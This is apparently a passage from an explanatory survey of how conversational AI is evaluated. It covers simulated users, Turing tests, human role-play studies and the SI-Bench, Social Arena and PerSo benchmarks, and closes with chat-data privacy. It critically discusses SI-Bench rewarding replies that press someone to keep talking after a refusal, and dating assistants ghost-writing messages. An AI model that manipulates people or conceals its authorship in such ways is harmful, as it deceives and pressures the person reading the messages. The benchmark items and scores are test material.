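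In document writing, people rated all the assistants about the same except for two small models, Phi-3 small and Phi-3 medium. If people and the simulator both put those two models' six averages at the bottom and agreed on nothing else, the correlation would still be about 0.5. The profile-based simulator's correlation was higher, at 0.70, but this is weaker evidence about the seven similar assistants than it seems.

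The profiles may also have given the simulator information about how well the assistant did in the real conversation. If an assistant explained things badly, its user probably asked for clarification often, and the profile would record this as the user's habit. The simulated user would then often ask the same assistant for clarification, which could lower the assistant's rating because of how the real conversation went.

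No simulator could match every individual rating, because people disagree. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 85% of the time. In 35% of these pairs, only one of them reached the right answer.

The researchers later used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants, and GPT-5 came first overall. They avoided the problem of hints by giving every assistant the same set of profiles. But the human ratings covered none of the newest models, and many of the differences between assistants were tiny. In document writing, 17 of the 18 had interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, while Phi-3 medium had 5.57. The simulation could separate Phi-3 medium from the rest, but the gaps among the others are weak evidence of which ones people would prefer.

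### Training an assistant with simulated users

Developers can also train an assistant with simulated users and then check it with real people. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) did this in *CollabLLM* with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They wanted to correct assistants' tendency to answer a vague request immediately instead of asking what the user means. Common training methods encourage this by rewarding each reply on its own, so a question gets no reward if it only helps two turns later.

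In CollabLLM, GPT-4o-mini plays a user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. The program then scores the whole conversation:

Reward = S − min(λ × T, 1) + J

S measures success at the task, such as whether the code works. T is the amount of text, λ sets the penalty for length, and J is a model judge's rating of the experience, from 0 to 1. The average reward over several simulated continuations shows which reply is likely to lead to a good conversation.

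In one test, the simulated user wanted a program to split a text file into words. The original model guessed the details and removed common words that the user wanted to keep. The trained model asked first, and its program worked. In simulated document writing, the judge's score for interactivity rose from 46 to 92 out of 100.

The researchers then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. User satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original model. One person complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Some CollabLLM users had to repeat information.

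Training with CollabLLM's simulated users made the assistant more helpful to real people, which is the strongest evidence that a simulation can be useful without being realistic. The simulated users were probably far from human. In the tests by Naous and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's imitation of users scored 0.04 out of 100 for naturalness on the AI-text detector, though CollabLLM used different prompts and its simulated users may have been more convincing.

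The simulation correctly identified the best assistant but was misleading about another. In simulated document writing, the version instructed to ask questions produced 12% less text than the original, which suggested that it would save time. With real people it took about 6% longer than the original, which the researchers attribute to its unnecessary questions. A simulated user doesn't get tired of answering, so a word count can miss the burden of these questions. The real people only wrote documents, so the gains in programming and maths have been shown only in simulation.

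### Passing as human

The best-known evidence that simulated speakers are realistic comes from the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had judges exchange messages with a person and a model at the same time, then decide which was the person. Judges who can't tell the two apart will pick the model as the person about half the time.

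UC San Diego's summary of the study, titled *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, reports that after five minutes, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, 56% of the time. Both models had a persona prompt that told them what character to play and how to write. Without it, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Judges chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. The researchers also separately tested 15-minute conversations, and nearly 500 people took part overall.

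Bergen said the models succeeded by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge. They needed instructions to make such mistakes. Students at the university were slightly better judges than people recruited online, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. This fits the critics' point about relationships, since shared experience is hard for a model to imitate.

Later studies have extended the test to other languages and settings. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder, but the model passed. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, judges who are usually right 65% of the time could easily have got this result by chance.

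Models have more trouble with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84% of the spoken conversations between a person and a machine. Over all the recordings, AI judges had an average accuracy of 45%, compared with 73% for human judges.

*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) used group discussions like those on social media. People found it harder to pick out the human discussion when Llama 3 70B had written the imitation than when GPT-4o had. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge, unlike longer telephone calls in the study by Mayor and colleagues.

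*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 37 AI systems, 1,916 human judges and six tasks. Only one task was conversation, so the overall gap could have narrowed without conversation improving as much as the other tasks.

### What each kind of success is worth

To pass as human, a model only has to play one convincing person. A model that always played the same sarcastic student might fool every judge, but a thousand conversations with that student would not represent a shop's customers. The Turing-test results therefore show that models can sound human in a short typed chat, but not that simulated users give accurate scores.

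Matching the frequencies of human behavior is harder because simulated users, as a group, must vary as much as people do. The right proportion must misunderstand, give up or write only three words. UserLM comes closer to this than an ordinary assistant does, but so far mostly on measures of wording and of when to end a chat. Progress can also be uneven, as with the fine-tuned model in the study of meetings, which matched the average human rating but repeated itself far too often.

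A simulator can predict human ratings without writing like a person. In SimulatorArena, simulated users with profiles wrote nearly twice as much per message as people did in document-writing tasks, yet their ratings still broadly followed people's. In Kantharuban and Mueller's study, however, a more human-like simulated customer gave a less accurate success rate. A persona prompt that works in a Turing test may therefore fail elsewhere, as one did in the Carnegie Mellon study.

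A tester choosing an assistant should therefore give the most weight to evidence about ratings. That evidence supports using simulation to screen out weak assistants in tutoring and document writing. It gives much weaker support for using simulation to choose between good ones, and it doesn't cover conversations in which saving face matters or in which it matters that the speakers know each other.

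In SimulatorArena, each conversation cost $5.33 to $6.50 with a person and about 10 cents with a simulated user. At those prices, a developer could use simulation to narrow a long list of assistants to the best three, then choose among them using 100 human conversations with each, which would cost less than $2,000 in total.

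## Human role-play: police interviews and medical examinations compared with real ones

In most of the comparisons so far, a language model played at least one of the speakers, so any difference from real conversation could have come from the model or from the invented situation. Role-play between people helps to separate these causes, because the situation is still invented but every speaker is human. The 451 people who replaced the simulated customers in the Carnegie Mellon study were also role-playing.

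Police forces, medical schools and companies use role-play to train and grade staff. Researchers have compared role-play with real police interviews, doctors' consultations and calls to vets, mainly to test whether the transcripts differ. None of these studies tested whether the people who score best in role-play also do best in the real job.

### How conversation analysis works

All three comparisons use conversation analysis, a method for studying how people get things done by talking. Researchers record a conversation and transcribe it, marking overlaps, audible breaths, changes in pitch, and pauses timed to the tenth of a second. For each turn, they then identify what the speaker is doing, such as greeting or refusing, and how the other speaker responds. By collecting many examples of the same action, they can find its usual form.

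In one call to a vet, the receptionist offers to book an appointment. The caller waits 0.6 seconds, says "uhm" and then "probably not right now". The delay, the "uhm" and the "probably" are typical of refusals. The receptionist replies "that's fine", treating the answer as a refusal even though the caller never says no.

Medical schools more often check whether role-play is realistic by asking participants afterwards if it felt real. Participants can sincerely say it did even if they talked differently than they would at work.

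### How police officers introduce themselves

In *The (in)authenticity of simulated talk*, Stokoe (2013) compared the openings of real British police interviews with those of training interviews, in which actors played the suspects. The police had recorded both for their own purposes, not for research.

Officers have to follow official guidelines at the start of an interview, but they must work out for themselves what to say. They did broadly the same things in role-played and real interviews, such as identifying everyone in the room, but how they did them differed between the two.

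In real interviews, officers introduced themselves with "I am" and their rank, PC (police constable). In training, they said "my name is" and then often raised the subject of first names. *Assessing health professionals' communication through role-play* (Atkins, 2019) describes officers asking whether they could use the suspect's first name. *Using conversation analysis to inform role play and simulated interaction* (Pilnick, Trusson and colleagues, 2018) describes a suspect being invited to use the officers' first names, which did not happen in the real interviews. Police training materials recommend this kind of talk about first names to build rapport.

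Stokoe concluded that officers in training exaggerated some actions, which made them visible and "assessable". An officer can build rapport by being patient or by asking about first names, but an assessor with a list of criteria will notice the question much more easily.

Officers also explained suspects' rights more elaborately in training than in real interviews, where the length of the explanation can depend on the suspect. Stokoe, Edwards and Edwards (2014), in *"No comment" responses to questions in police investigative interviews*, give two examples from a collection of 125 real interviews. One officer told a teenager that he did not have to say anything but that silence might harm his defence, asked if he was "happy with that", and moved on when he said yes. Another asked an 18-year-old what he thought the warning meant. He said "dunno" and laughed, so the officer explained it at length.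 A long explanation in training can therefore be realistic, but if the suspect doesn't need it, the officer may be giving it for the assessor.

Some actions occurred only in training. According to Pilnick and colleagues, participants made in-jokes and talked to each other before the "proper" interview began. They probably did this less because they were being assessed than because everyone knew it was an exercise.

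### "Tell me more about that"

Atkins studied an exam for British GPs (family doctors) in which candidates see actors playing patients while an examiner watches. She compared 50 of these consultations, half from candidates who passed and half from those who failed, with 37 real ones from London surgeries. She used software to find phrases that were unusually common in the exam, then used conversation analysis to examine how speakers used them.

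Seven of the ten most common groups of three to five words in the exam were versions of "can you tell me a bit more about". Real doctors hardly ever said this. In 28 of the 50 exam consultations, the phrase came soon after the patient described the problem.

In one medical exam case, an actor playing a Ms Ainscombe begins with scripted lines. She says that her sister's baby has cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease, and that she wonders whether her own children will get it. One candidate who passed said he was sorry to hear about her sister and asked her to tell him a bit more. Another said "oh dear" and made the same request. Neither learned much from asking. The first got a few halting sentences and was soon asking yes-or-no questions.

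Real patients needed less encouragement to talk. One man, asked how the doctor could help, described a sudden attack of breathlessness, the panic that followed and how he had felt since, while the doctor said little more than "mhm", "sure" and "yeah". In another consultation, the doctor said "morning", turned from her computer and looked at the patient, who began to talk about exhaustion, dizziness and bullying at work. The doctor didn't speak again for almost two minutes. She nodded from time to time and passed the woman a box of tissues when she started crying.

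Real doctors and successful exam candidates both showed concern, but the candidates put it into words. A candidate who stayed silent for two minutes would probably gain nothing, because the actor would have finished the script. Patients' answers to the opening question lasted 11.1 seconds on average in the exam, compared with 27 seconds for real patients in earlier research that Atkins cites. Candidates took up 68% of the speaking time, compared with 61% for real doctors.

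Examiners complained that candidates sounded "formulaic", but those who passed used formulaic phrases slightly more often. The timing of the phrases seems to have mattered. Dr Malik, who failed the Ainscombe case, responded to the patient's news with "sure, sure" and asked whether she had found out recently. He later asked her to tell him a bit more about herself, and she replied, "what would you like to know". He then asked whether she worked, although he had just said he knew she was a secretary. He received feedback that he had not shown sensitivity to her feelings.

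The actor may have made Dr Malik's task harder. She delivered both scripted sentences as one turn with the two successful candidates, but with him she let her voice fall after the first sentence, closed her mouth and nodded four times, as if waiting for a reply. His silence at that point could have looked cold. The other two had no such pause to fill, although the exam was supposed to give every candidate the same patient.

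The study doesn't prove that the phrase helped anyone pass, since the better candidates may have been better doctors who also knew the exam's conventions. The two sets of consultations also covered different problems. Many exam cases were emotionally difficult, while some real patients seem to have come for something as simple as a certificate, which gives a doctor little reason to ask for more. But real patients with distressing problems gave long openings, which suggests that the subject matter doesn't explain the whole difference.

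### When only the caller knows

Everyone in police training and the GP exam knows that the conversation is staged, but in a mystery shopper's call only the shopper knows. Companies hire mystery shoppers to pose as customers and report on the service. *Can humans simulate talking like other humans?* (Stokoe, Sikveland and colleagues, 2020) compared 48 calls by mystery shoppers to veterinary practices in the UK and Ireland with 63 by real pet owners.

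Real owners mostly wanted appointments. The shoppers almost always asked what something cost or how it worked, though nobody had scripted this, and turned down offers of appointments. The caller who said "probably not right now" was a shopper. The shoppers' calls averaged 1 minute 18 seconds and the real ones 1 minute 50 seconds.

The shoppers also talked about their pets differently. Real owners volunteered the animal's name in 17 of the 63 calls, as in "my lab Brownie", but no shopper did. Most callers in both groups said "my", but shoppers said "a kitten" or "a puppy" more often than owners did. When a receptionist asked one shopper how much the dog weighed, the shopper repeated the question and answered, "oh I've no idea".

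Two calls about putting an animal to sleep show a bigger difference. A real owner, audibly upset, started to say that the vet needed to put her rabbit to sleep, but stopped before the word "sleep" and asked if she could be there. A shopper also hesitated, but finished the phrase and asked how much it would cost.

These differences limit what a company can learn about its receptionists. One real owner rang to cancel her dog's socialisation class because she had an infected insect bite. The receptionist exclaimed, "Oh my god", and said it was awful. A receptionist who responds well to such news can't show it when a caller asks for the price of a vaccination.

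### Nothing at stake, or somebody watching?

The researchers attribute the differences mainly to role-players having nothing at stake in the situation and to people under assessment talking partly for the assessor. Atkins compares the examiner to the audience of a television interview. Television interviewers tend not to say "oh" or "mhm" after an answer, because the answer is meant for the viewers. Similarly, an exam candidate's "sorry to hear that" is meant for the examiner as well as the patient.

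In the mystery calls, the shoppers were assessing the receptionists and so had no examiner to impress. They still didn't talk like real customers, so an audience can't be the only cause of the difference.

Some evidence also suggests that people behave differently when they think they are being assessed, even when the customers are the same kind of people. Stokoe and colleagues cite research in which service workers said they could recognise mystery shoppers. The workers said they followed the company's script when they thought someone was grading them and dropped it otherwise. This evidence is self-reported, but it fits the training interviews, in which officers exaggerated the behaviours that their training recommended. Staff may also sometimes be more aware of the staging than companies assume.

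The effect of stakes is harder to isolate because people with nothing at stake often lack information too. The shopper may not have known the dog's weight because there was no dog and nobody had supplied a figure. The actor playing Ms Ainscombe gave a short opening because her script was short, which Atkins suggests may be partly why candidates asked for more. Pilnick and colleagues describe a study of surgical consultations in which real patients explained their symptoms as part of a longer history that had led to their referral. Actors presented the same sort of symptoms as strange and new, and didn't mention the referral. A better briefing could fix much of this without giving the actors anything to lose.

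A briefing would help less with the owner who couldn't say "sleep", because an actor could imitate her only after someone had noticed that real owners do this. A study could test the two explanations more clearly by having the same doctors see the same actors with and without an examiner, and by varying how much the actors knew about their characters, but none of these studies did that.

### Is role-play good enough for teaching and exams?

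Role-play lets a student practise telling someone that they have cancer without hurting a patient. The student can stop, get advice from the actor and try again, and also has to think of replies in real time. Some researchers cited by Pilnick and colleagues argue that these benefits matter more than authenticity, and that a lack of it isn't necessarily a problem in training.

There is some evidence that what people learn in role-play carries over to real conversations. In one study in Pilnick and colleagues' review, health workers took the same communication course with either actors or real patients. Most groups improved, and the skills observed with actors and patients didn't differ significantly. This doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good.

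The main argument for role-play in exams is fairness. Real patients differ so much that one candidate might see someone with a sore throat and another someone who has been bereaved. With actors, examiners can give every candidate the same case and make sure it covers what they want to test. Dr Malik's consultation shows that this control is imperfect, but it is still much better than leaving the choice of patient to chance.

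An exam can compare candidates fairly and still measure the wrong skill. Stokoe warns that people may score well for rapport-building behaviour that they would never use at work. Conversely, a doctor who is good at listening quietly may fail for not expressing sympathy aloud. Stokoe and colleagues cite a concern that doctors who trained overseas may be at a disadvantage, because they have to learn the conventions of the exam as well as those of the surgery. A little exaggeration does little harm in teaching, but when an exam decides whether someone may practise, the examiners should know whether its marks predict how candidates treat real patients. These studies provide no figures on that.

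Stokoe's alternative is to train people on recordings of real conversations. In the Conversation Analytic Role-play Method (Stokoe, 2014), a trainer plays an anonymised recording with a transcript that appears in time with the speech. The trainer stops it at a critical point, and the trainees discuss whether the conversation is going well and what might help. Mediators have used the method to study how their wording and pauses affect people who ring them for help. In 2025, Stokoe was still publishing on its use in companies, public bodies and charities.

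A related one-day course taught trainee neurologists to begin with an open question and tolerate silence. Patients' descriptions of their seizures can help a doctor tell epilepsy from other conditions, but only if the doctor lets them talk. In recordings of real consultations before and after the course, the doctors became much better at getting patients to tell their stories.

But watching recordings doesn't give trainees practice at replying under pressure or feedback on their own performance, and the quieter members of a group may say little. Pilnick and colleagues therefore suggest combining the methods by using recordings of real patients to teach actors how such patients talk. This takes time and expertise, but it would keep the advantages of live practice. Stokoe and colleagues similarly suggest that mystery-shopping companies study real calls first, then have their shoppers make appointments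 and later cancel them.

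## SI-Bench: testing models on real chats from a social networking app

Huang and colleagues built SI-Bench, released in October 2025, from 2,221 real chats between users of a Chinese social networking app. Each chat ends with a message that is hard to answer, and the model under test writes the user's reply. SI-Bench is an alternative to simulation, but it doesn't show what simulation gets wrong, because the researchers didn't test the same models on simulated chats.

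The paper doesn't name the app. Its authors work for Hello Group, which runs the Chinese dating apps Momo and Tantan. Global Dating Insights' *Hello Group Bets on AI Chat Tools to Revive Chinese Dating Apps* reports that the company was testing an assistant on Momo that suggests messages to men during their conversations. In SI-Bench, the model also writes as somebody else, so the task closely resembles the assistant's work and is less like that of a chatbot that talks in its own voice.

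### Twelve kinds of difficult message

The researchers looked for moments when a bad reply could end the conversation or damage the relationship, and sorted them into twelve types. In six of these, the user can't be sure what the other person means. In the other six, the meaning is usually clearer, but the two people are negotiating how close they are or who has more power. The messages in the table are invented examples, not quotations from SI-Bench.

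| Group | Situation | Example of a message to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Implied meaning | Euphemism | "Your singing is very distinctive." |
| Implied meaning | Irony or sarcasm | "Only three days to reply, I'm honoured." |
| Implied meaning | Humour | "My cat has read your profile and has concerns." |
| Implied meaning | Hint | "That hotpot place looks good, but it's no fun going alone." |
| Equivocation | Ambiguity | "You're not like the other men on here." |
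| Equivocation | Vagueness | "Maybe some time." |
| Relational distance | Rejection | "I don't want to meet up." |
| Relational distance | Push-pull | "Mm." (after an evening of long, warm messages) |
| Relational test | Value test | "Do you own a flat?" |
| Relational test | Authenticity test | "Is that really you in the photo?" |
| Relational test | Commitment test | "How many other girls are you chatting to?" |
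| Relational test | Counter-test | "Do you interrogate everyone like this?" (after the user asked her age) |

The woman who mentions the hotpot place probably wants an invitation, and her hint lets the user offer one before she has to ask. In the push-pull example, she is warm and then suddenly cool. She may want to see whether he will chase her, or she may be falling asleep. In the commitment test, she checks how serious he is about her. In the counter-test, she challenges his question instead of answering it.

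Huang and colleagues distinguish implied meaning from equivocation by whether the sender has a definite meaning in mind. The woman who gave the hint knows what she wants, but someone who writes "maybe some time" may be avoiding both yes and no because either would cause trouble. Tom may have been doing this when he answered the bowling invitation with "we'll see lol". The researchers think the best response to equivocation is to ask for clarification rather than guess.

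Four annotators worked in pairs to choose the chats. One labelled a chat and justified the label, the other reviewed it independently, and the researchers kept the chat only if the two annotators agreed completely. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes messages that two careful readers would interpret differently, and those may be some of the hardest to answer.

### Scoring the reasoning and the reply

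The researchers scored eight models on 312 of the chats. Each model answered every chat twice, once directly and once after writing an analysis in five parts. The format draws on a 1994 theory of how children process social events. For the hotpot message, a good analysis might say:

- **Motivation:** she wants him to invite her.
- **Cause:** she said earlier that she has just moved to the city and knows few people.
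- **Emotional attitude:** she is hopeful but doesn't want to look eager.
- **Social intention:** he wants to get to know her better.
- **Communicative strategy:** he should make an offer that she can easily turn down.

The reply could be no longer than 15 Chinese characters, roughly ten words or fewer.

Three graduate students with backgrounds in psychology and linguistics scored each part of the analysis and each reply 0, 5 or 10. A part of the analysis scored 0 if it contained errors, 5 if it was right but superficial, and 10 if it showed deep insight. A reply scored 0 if it was stiff, harmed the relationship or used an unsuitable strategy. It scored 5 if it was fluent and safe but passive or defensive, and 10 if it actively led the conversation and conveyed "social value and personal charisma".

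The annotators didn't know which of the two replies had followed an analysis. If they gave both the same score, they still had to choose the better one. Their agreement was 0.712, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By a common convention, a value of that size supports only tentative conclusions.

For comparison, a graduate student with a background in psychology, whom the researchers call the human expert, did the same task, writing 1,560 short analyses and 624 replies.

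### Better analyses, worse replies

The table averages the five analysis scores into two, one for understanding the other person (motivation, cause and emotional attitude) and one for planning a response (intention and strategy). The last column shows how often annotators preferred the reply written after the analysis to the direct reply.

| Who replied | Understanding | Planning | Direct reply | Reply after analysis | Reply after analysis preferred |
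|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.40 | 6.13 | 43.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8.4 | 7.6 | 5.94 | 5.73 | 37.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.47 | 5.06 | 32.9% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 7.9 | 7.6 | 5.37 | 5.07 | 31.2% |
| Claude-4-Opus | 8.0 | 7.1 | 5.28 | 5.32 | 37.8% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character | 3.3 | 6.4 | 5.00 | 4.63 | 33.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6.7 | 7.3 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 33.2% |
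| GPT-4o | 6.3 | 7.0 | 4.54 | 5.07 | 48.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 5.8 | 7.5 | 4.47 | 4.85 | 39.0% |

The best models analysed the chats better than the expert but wrote worse replies, a pattern Huang and colleagues call a "thought-action gap". Almost all of the models' lead in analysis came from understanding the other person. The expert planned responses about as well as the best models, and scored slightly higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro on strategy (7.11 against 6.99). Some of the models' trouble may therefore start when they decide what to do, before they word the reply.

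Good understanding also didn't guarantee a good reply. Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character, a model made for role-play, scored 3.3 for understanding, compared with 6.3 for GPT-4o, but it wrote better direct replies.

The models may have outscored the expert on understanding partly because they wrote more. Their analyses were longer and more varied than the expert's, and the scoring favoured detail. To score 10 for cause, for instance, an analysis had to connect several pieces of information from the chat. Someone who has to write 1,560 analyses by hand will probably keep them short, so the expert may have noticed more than they wrote down.

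The expert's lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro in replies is also uncertain, because it was only 0.46 points and another expert could easily have scored half a point more or less. The researchers acknowledge that one person may not show how well experts can do.

Models had the most trouble analysing indirect messages. The four situations with the lowest reasoning scores were euphemism, ambiguity, irony or sarcasm, and vagueness, while the four relational tests were all among the top five. The researchers conclude that models rely on surface meaning, which is plausible for euphemism and irony. But the sender of an ambiguous or vague message may not have had a settled meaning in mind, and the annotators could not ask.

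### "Shift the topic"

Annotators preferred direct replies for all eight models and for the expert. To find out why, the researchers looked at cases where the analysis and the direct reply both scored 10 but the reply written after the analysis scored 0.

In the SI-Bench paper's example, two people are negotiating whether to have a call, and the analysis recommends the strategy "shift the topic". The reply written after the analysis takes this literally and changes the subject. The direct reply moves away from the call more naturally by offering some light company, which lets both people save face.

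Suppose Lin has suggested a call, and Yue writes, "I've been talking all day, my throat hurts." A model that has just written "shift the topic" might reply, "What films do you like?", which ignores her message. "Rest your voice, let's just type" also drops the idea of a call, but it responds to what she said.

The researchers think that analysis makes models focus on details and neglect the relationship. But their analysis prompt may have contributed to the problem. It listed techniques to choose from, including changing the subject, and required the reply to match the chosen technique, even if the result sounded odd. The researchers also selected cases in which the direct reply scored 10 and the reply written after analysis scored 0, so every example was bound to show analysis doing harm.

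The average scores are more mixed. GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-Max and, by a tiny margin, Claude-4-Opus scored higher when they replied after the analysis, even though annotators preferred their direct replies more often. This can happen because annotators had to pick a reply even when both had equal scores. Suppose nine out of ten pairs have equal scores, and annotators prefer the direct reply in six of those nine. In the tenth pair, the reply after analysis scores 10 and the direct reply scores 5. The replies after analysis win only 40% of the time, but their average score is half a point higher. For GPT-4o, annotators preferred the reply after analysis 48.6% of the time, which is too close to half to show a real preference in 312 chats.

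The researchers also tested four models on 100 chats each, leaving out one part of the analysis at a time. Without the motivation part, Doubao-1.5-Pro's average rose from 4.32 to 5.91, apparently because the model was bad at identifying motives and a wrong analysis hurt more than skipping that part. All four models did worse without the strategy part, though two of them by only 0.3 points or less. A developer could therefore try a shorter analysis before dropping it altogether.

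### Does thinking hurt newer models?

SI-Bench compared one form of written analysis with none. Many newer models think before they answer without being told to, as Gemini-2.5-Pro already did. Studies of this built-in thinking have had mixed results.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking and non-thinking models on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Neither kind was consistently better. On stories about what one character thinks another believes, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 84% to 69% as the researchers raised its thinking effort. However, they limited most models' output to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated at about the length where that limit would cut an answer off, so some of the failures may have been unfinished answers.

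Thinking can also change how a model interprets a sentence. People usually infer from "Some boys play" that not all of them do. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, found that thinking weakened this inference, or a similar one for "or", in 30 of 40 open models and in GPT-5. Models often accepted the everyday reading early in their thinking and rejected it later. DeepSeek-V4 showed the opposite effect, and the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the format of the question.

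But the same study found that thinking generally didn't harm, and sometimes improved, models' understanding of replies that depend on context, such as answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves". The hints in SI-Bench are of this kind, so the study gives little reason to expect that thinking would make a model miss them. However, it didn't test whether thinking makes the model's own replies more awkward.

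### Is a good reply one that takes control?

SI-Bench prompted the models to influence the conversation effectively and build a deep connection. It scored replies by the same standard, so a kind and honest reply could get only 5 if it left the user in a "lower or weaker position".

This standard is hardest to defend when the other person says no. If someone writes "I don't want to meet up", a decent reply might be "No problem, I understand." That respects the refusal but doesn't move the conversation forward, so it would probably score 5, while a clever reply that kept the person talking could score 10. The researchers describe such situations as tests of whether a model can repair the relationship and keep the conversation going. They don't treat accepting the refusal as the best outcome.

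Social intelligence includes acting well towards other people, and persuading someone to continue a conversation she wants to end isn't always acting well. Some models may have scored lower because their developers trained them to be cautious about manipulation, not because they lacked skill. Scoring for honesty and respect could change the ranking, and the researchers could check this with little extra work by having annotators rescore the same replies.

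The standard matters even more if a company uses the results to choose or train a dating assistant, because the woman reading the messages may think the man wrote them himself, when a model is choosing the words most likely to influence her.

### What the real chats add

The chats in SI-Bench contain dialect, slang and colloquial phrases, so the models at least had to read the kind of language that simulated users often avoid. However, the annotators judged only one reply, limited to 15 characters. That limit hides a difference found in other comparisons, where models wrote much longer turns than people.

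The researchers also shortened long chats, which may have removed some of the shared history that makes real chats valuable. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often such history matters in 27,218 messages from ten people's chats with an AI companion. In a random sample, only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on anything outside the current thread. When one did, the furthest message it depended on was typically more than 2,000 messages back. If chats between people are similar, shortening usually does little harm. But SI-Bench consists of unusual moments, and a commitment test could easily refer to a promise made weeks earlier.

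No one appears to have tested whether models rank in the same order on simulated chats as on real ones, though the experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could have a model write chats that pose the same twelve problems, then have the same models answer both sets and the same annotators score the replies. If the order matched, simulated chats would be good enough for choosing between models.

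### Newer models on invented scenes and real arguments

No one appears to have published SI-Bench scores for the leading models of late 2026, and all eight tested models are several generations old. Two tests from October 2026 cover similar questions with somewhat newer models.

In *Social Arena*, Wang and colleagues used 5,702 scenes, all written by a model. Human annotators compared replies by 15 models, and GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 ranked highest. The annotators also explained their choices, and six of the ten most common themes in their comments concerned what the character did. Most of these comments were negative. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble acting than understanding.

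This is close to SI-Bench's main result, so real chats don't seem necessary to find such a gap. The evidence is indirect, since people may comment more often on a character's behaviour just because it is easier to see. The study also found that rankings changed with the type of scene. For example, the models' order in romantic scenes was a relatively poor guide to their order in conflicts. A company choosing a model to help colleagues settle disputes should be wary of relying on SI-Bench, however realistic its chats are.

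*PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations and found nearly the opposite. Its 200 threads came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters mark a reply that changes their view with a symbol called a delta. The model saw the opinion and two replies, and had to pick the reply that earned a delta. In a separate task, it predicted what the poster would believe, feel and intend after reading a reply. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

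| Task | Best model | Best of three people | Average of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the persuasive reply | 76.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| Predicting belief | 83.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Predicting emotion | 59.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| Predicting intent | 80.5 | 85.0 | 72.5 |

Qwen-3.5-397B was best at picking replies and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at predicting reactions. The best model was slightly ahead of the best person in what the researchers call behavioural intelligence and slightly behind in understanding. Picking the better of two replies is much easier than writing one, so the result doesn't contradict SI-Bench. The human figures are rough because all three people were computer science students and each picked replies in only 20 threads, so one more correct answer would have added 5 points.

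PerSo's great advantage is that the poster decided which reply worked, whereas annotators in SI-Bench could only imagine how the other person would have reacted. A model can still do fairly well in PerSo without much insight, because the successful replies were 56% longer on average. When the researchers removed the threads with the biggest differences in length, all the models did slightly worse, but their ranking hardly changed.

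Thinking had mixed effects here too. It raised the largest Qwen model's score for emotion from 41% to 49% but lowered its score for picking replies from 76% to 73%.

### Consent and privacy

In their ethics statement, Huang and colleagues say their use of the chats complied with the app's terms of service, but they don't mention asking the users. They removed identifying details and then put the dataset on a public website. The terms may allow this, but people who accept them to meet others probably don't expect strangers to download their chats, such as one in which a woman tries to turn a man down.

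*Wiki-Talkie* (2026), a test built on Wikipedia discussions, also relied on terms of use because asking so many contributors for permission wasn't feasible. Those discussions were public from the start, but people must still request access to the dataset. SI-Bench contains much more private material but is released more openly.

Getting consent is harder for chats than for most personal data because each chat belongs to at least two people. In *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026), a researcher studied his or her own messages on LINE, a messaging app, without the explicit consent of the other people in the chats. The researcher called this a substantial ethical limitation and didn't release the messages. Asking everyone is possible, at least in a small group. For *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), researchers contacted every member of a group chat whose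 messages they used and recorded each person's consent. An app company would have a much bigger task, but it could ask both users before including a chat and leave it out if either declined.

Removing names gives only limited protection. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), AI agents with web search tried to identify the people behind interview transcripts. After the researchers masked names and similar details, at least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of a sample. The transcripts were synthetic and used public information about real people, so ordinary users of a dating app should be harder to identify.

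Writing style can also identify people. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports that an attacker could link at least one anonymised conversation to its author for about 10% of users in WildChat and 50% to 75% in another collection. The attacker's threshold also accepted 10% of false matches. A former partner could recognise the conversation without any of these methods.

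Stronger privacy protection can make the chats less authentic. The ten people in RealCompanion explicitly consented to the release, and Behnam and colleagues had a model rewrite every message. They tried to preserve each person's style, but the rewriting removed the original wording, which is part of what critics want from real chats. The researchers haven't measured how the rewriting affects scores.

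Controlled access would avoid that trade-off. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), researchers collected people's chat histories with their consent but decided against releasing them publicly. Academics can instead apply to use part of the data under an agreement that forbids them to identify anyone or pass the data on. This approach seems better for private chats, although it makes results harder for outsiders to check.

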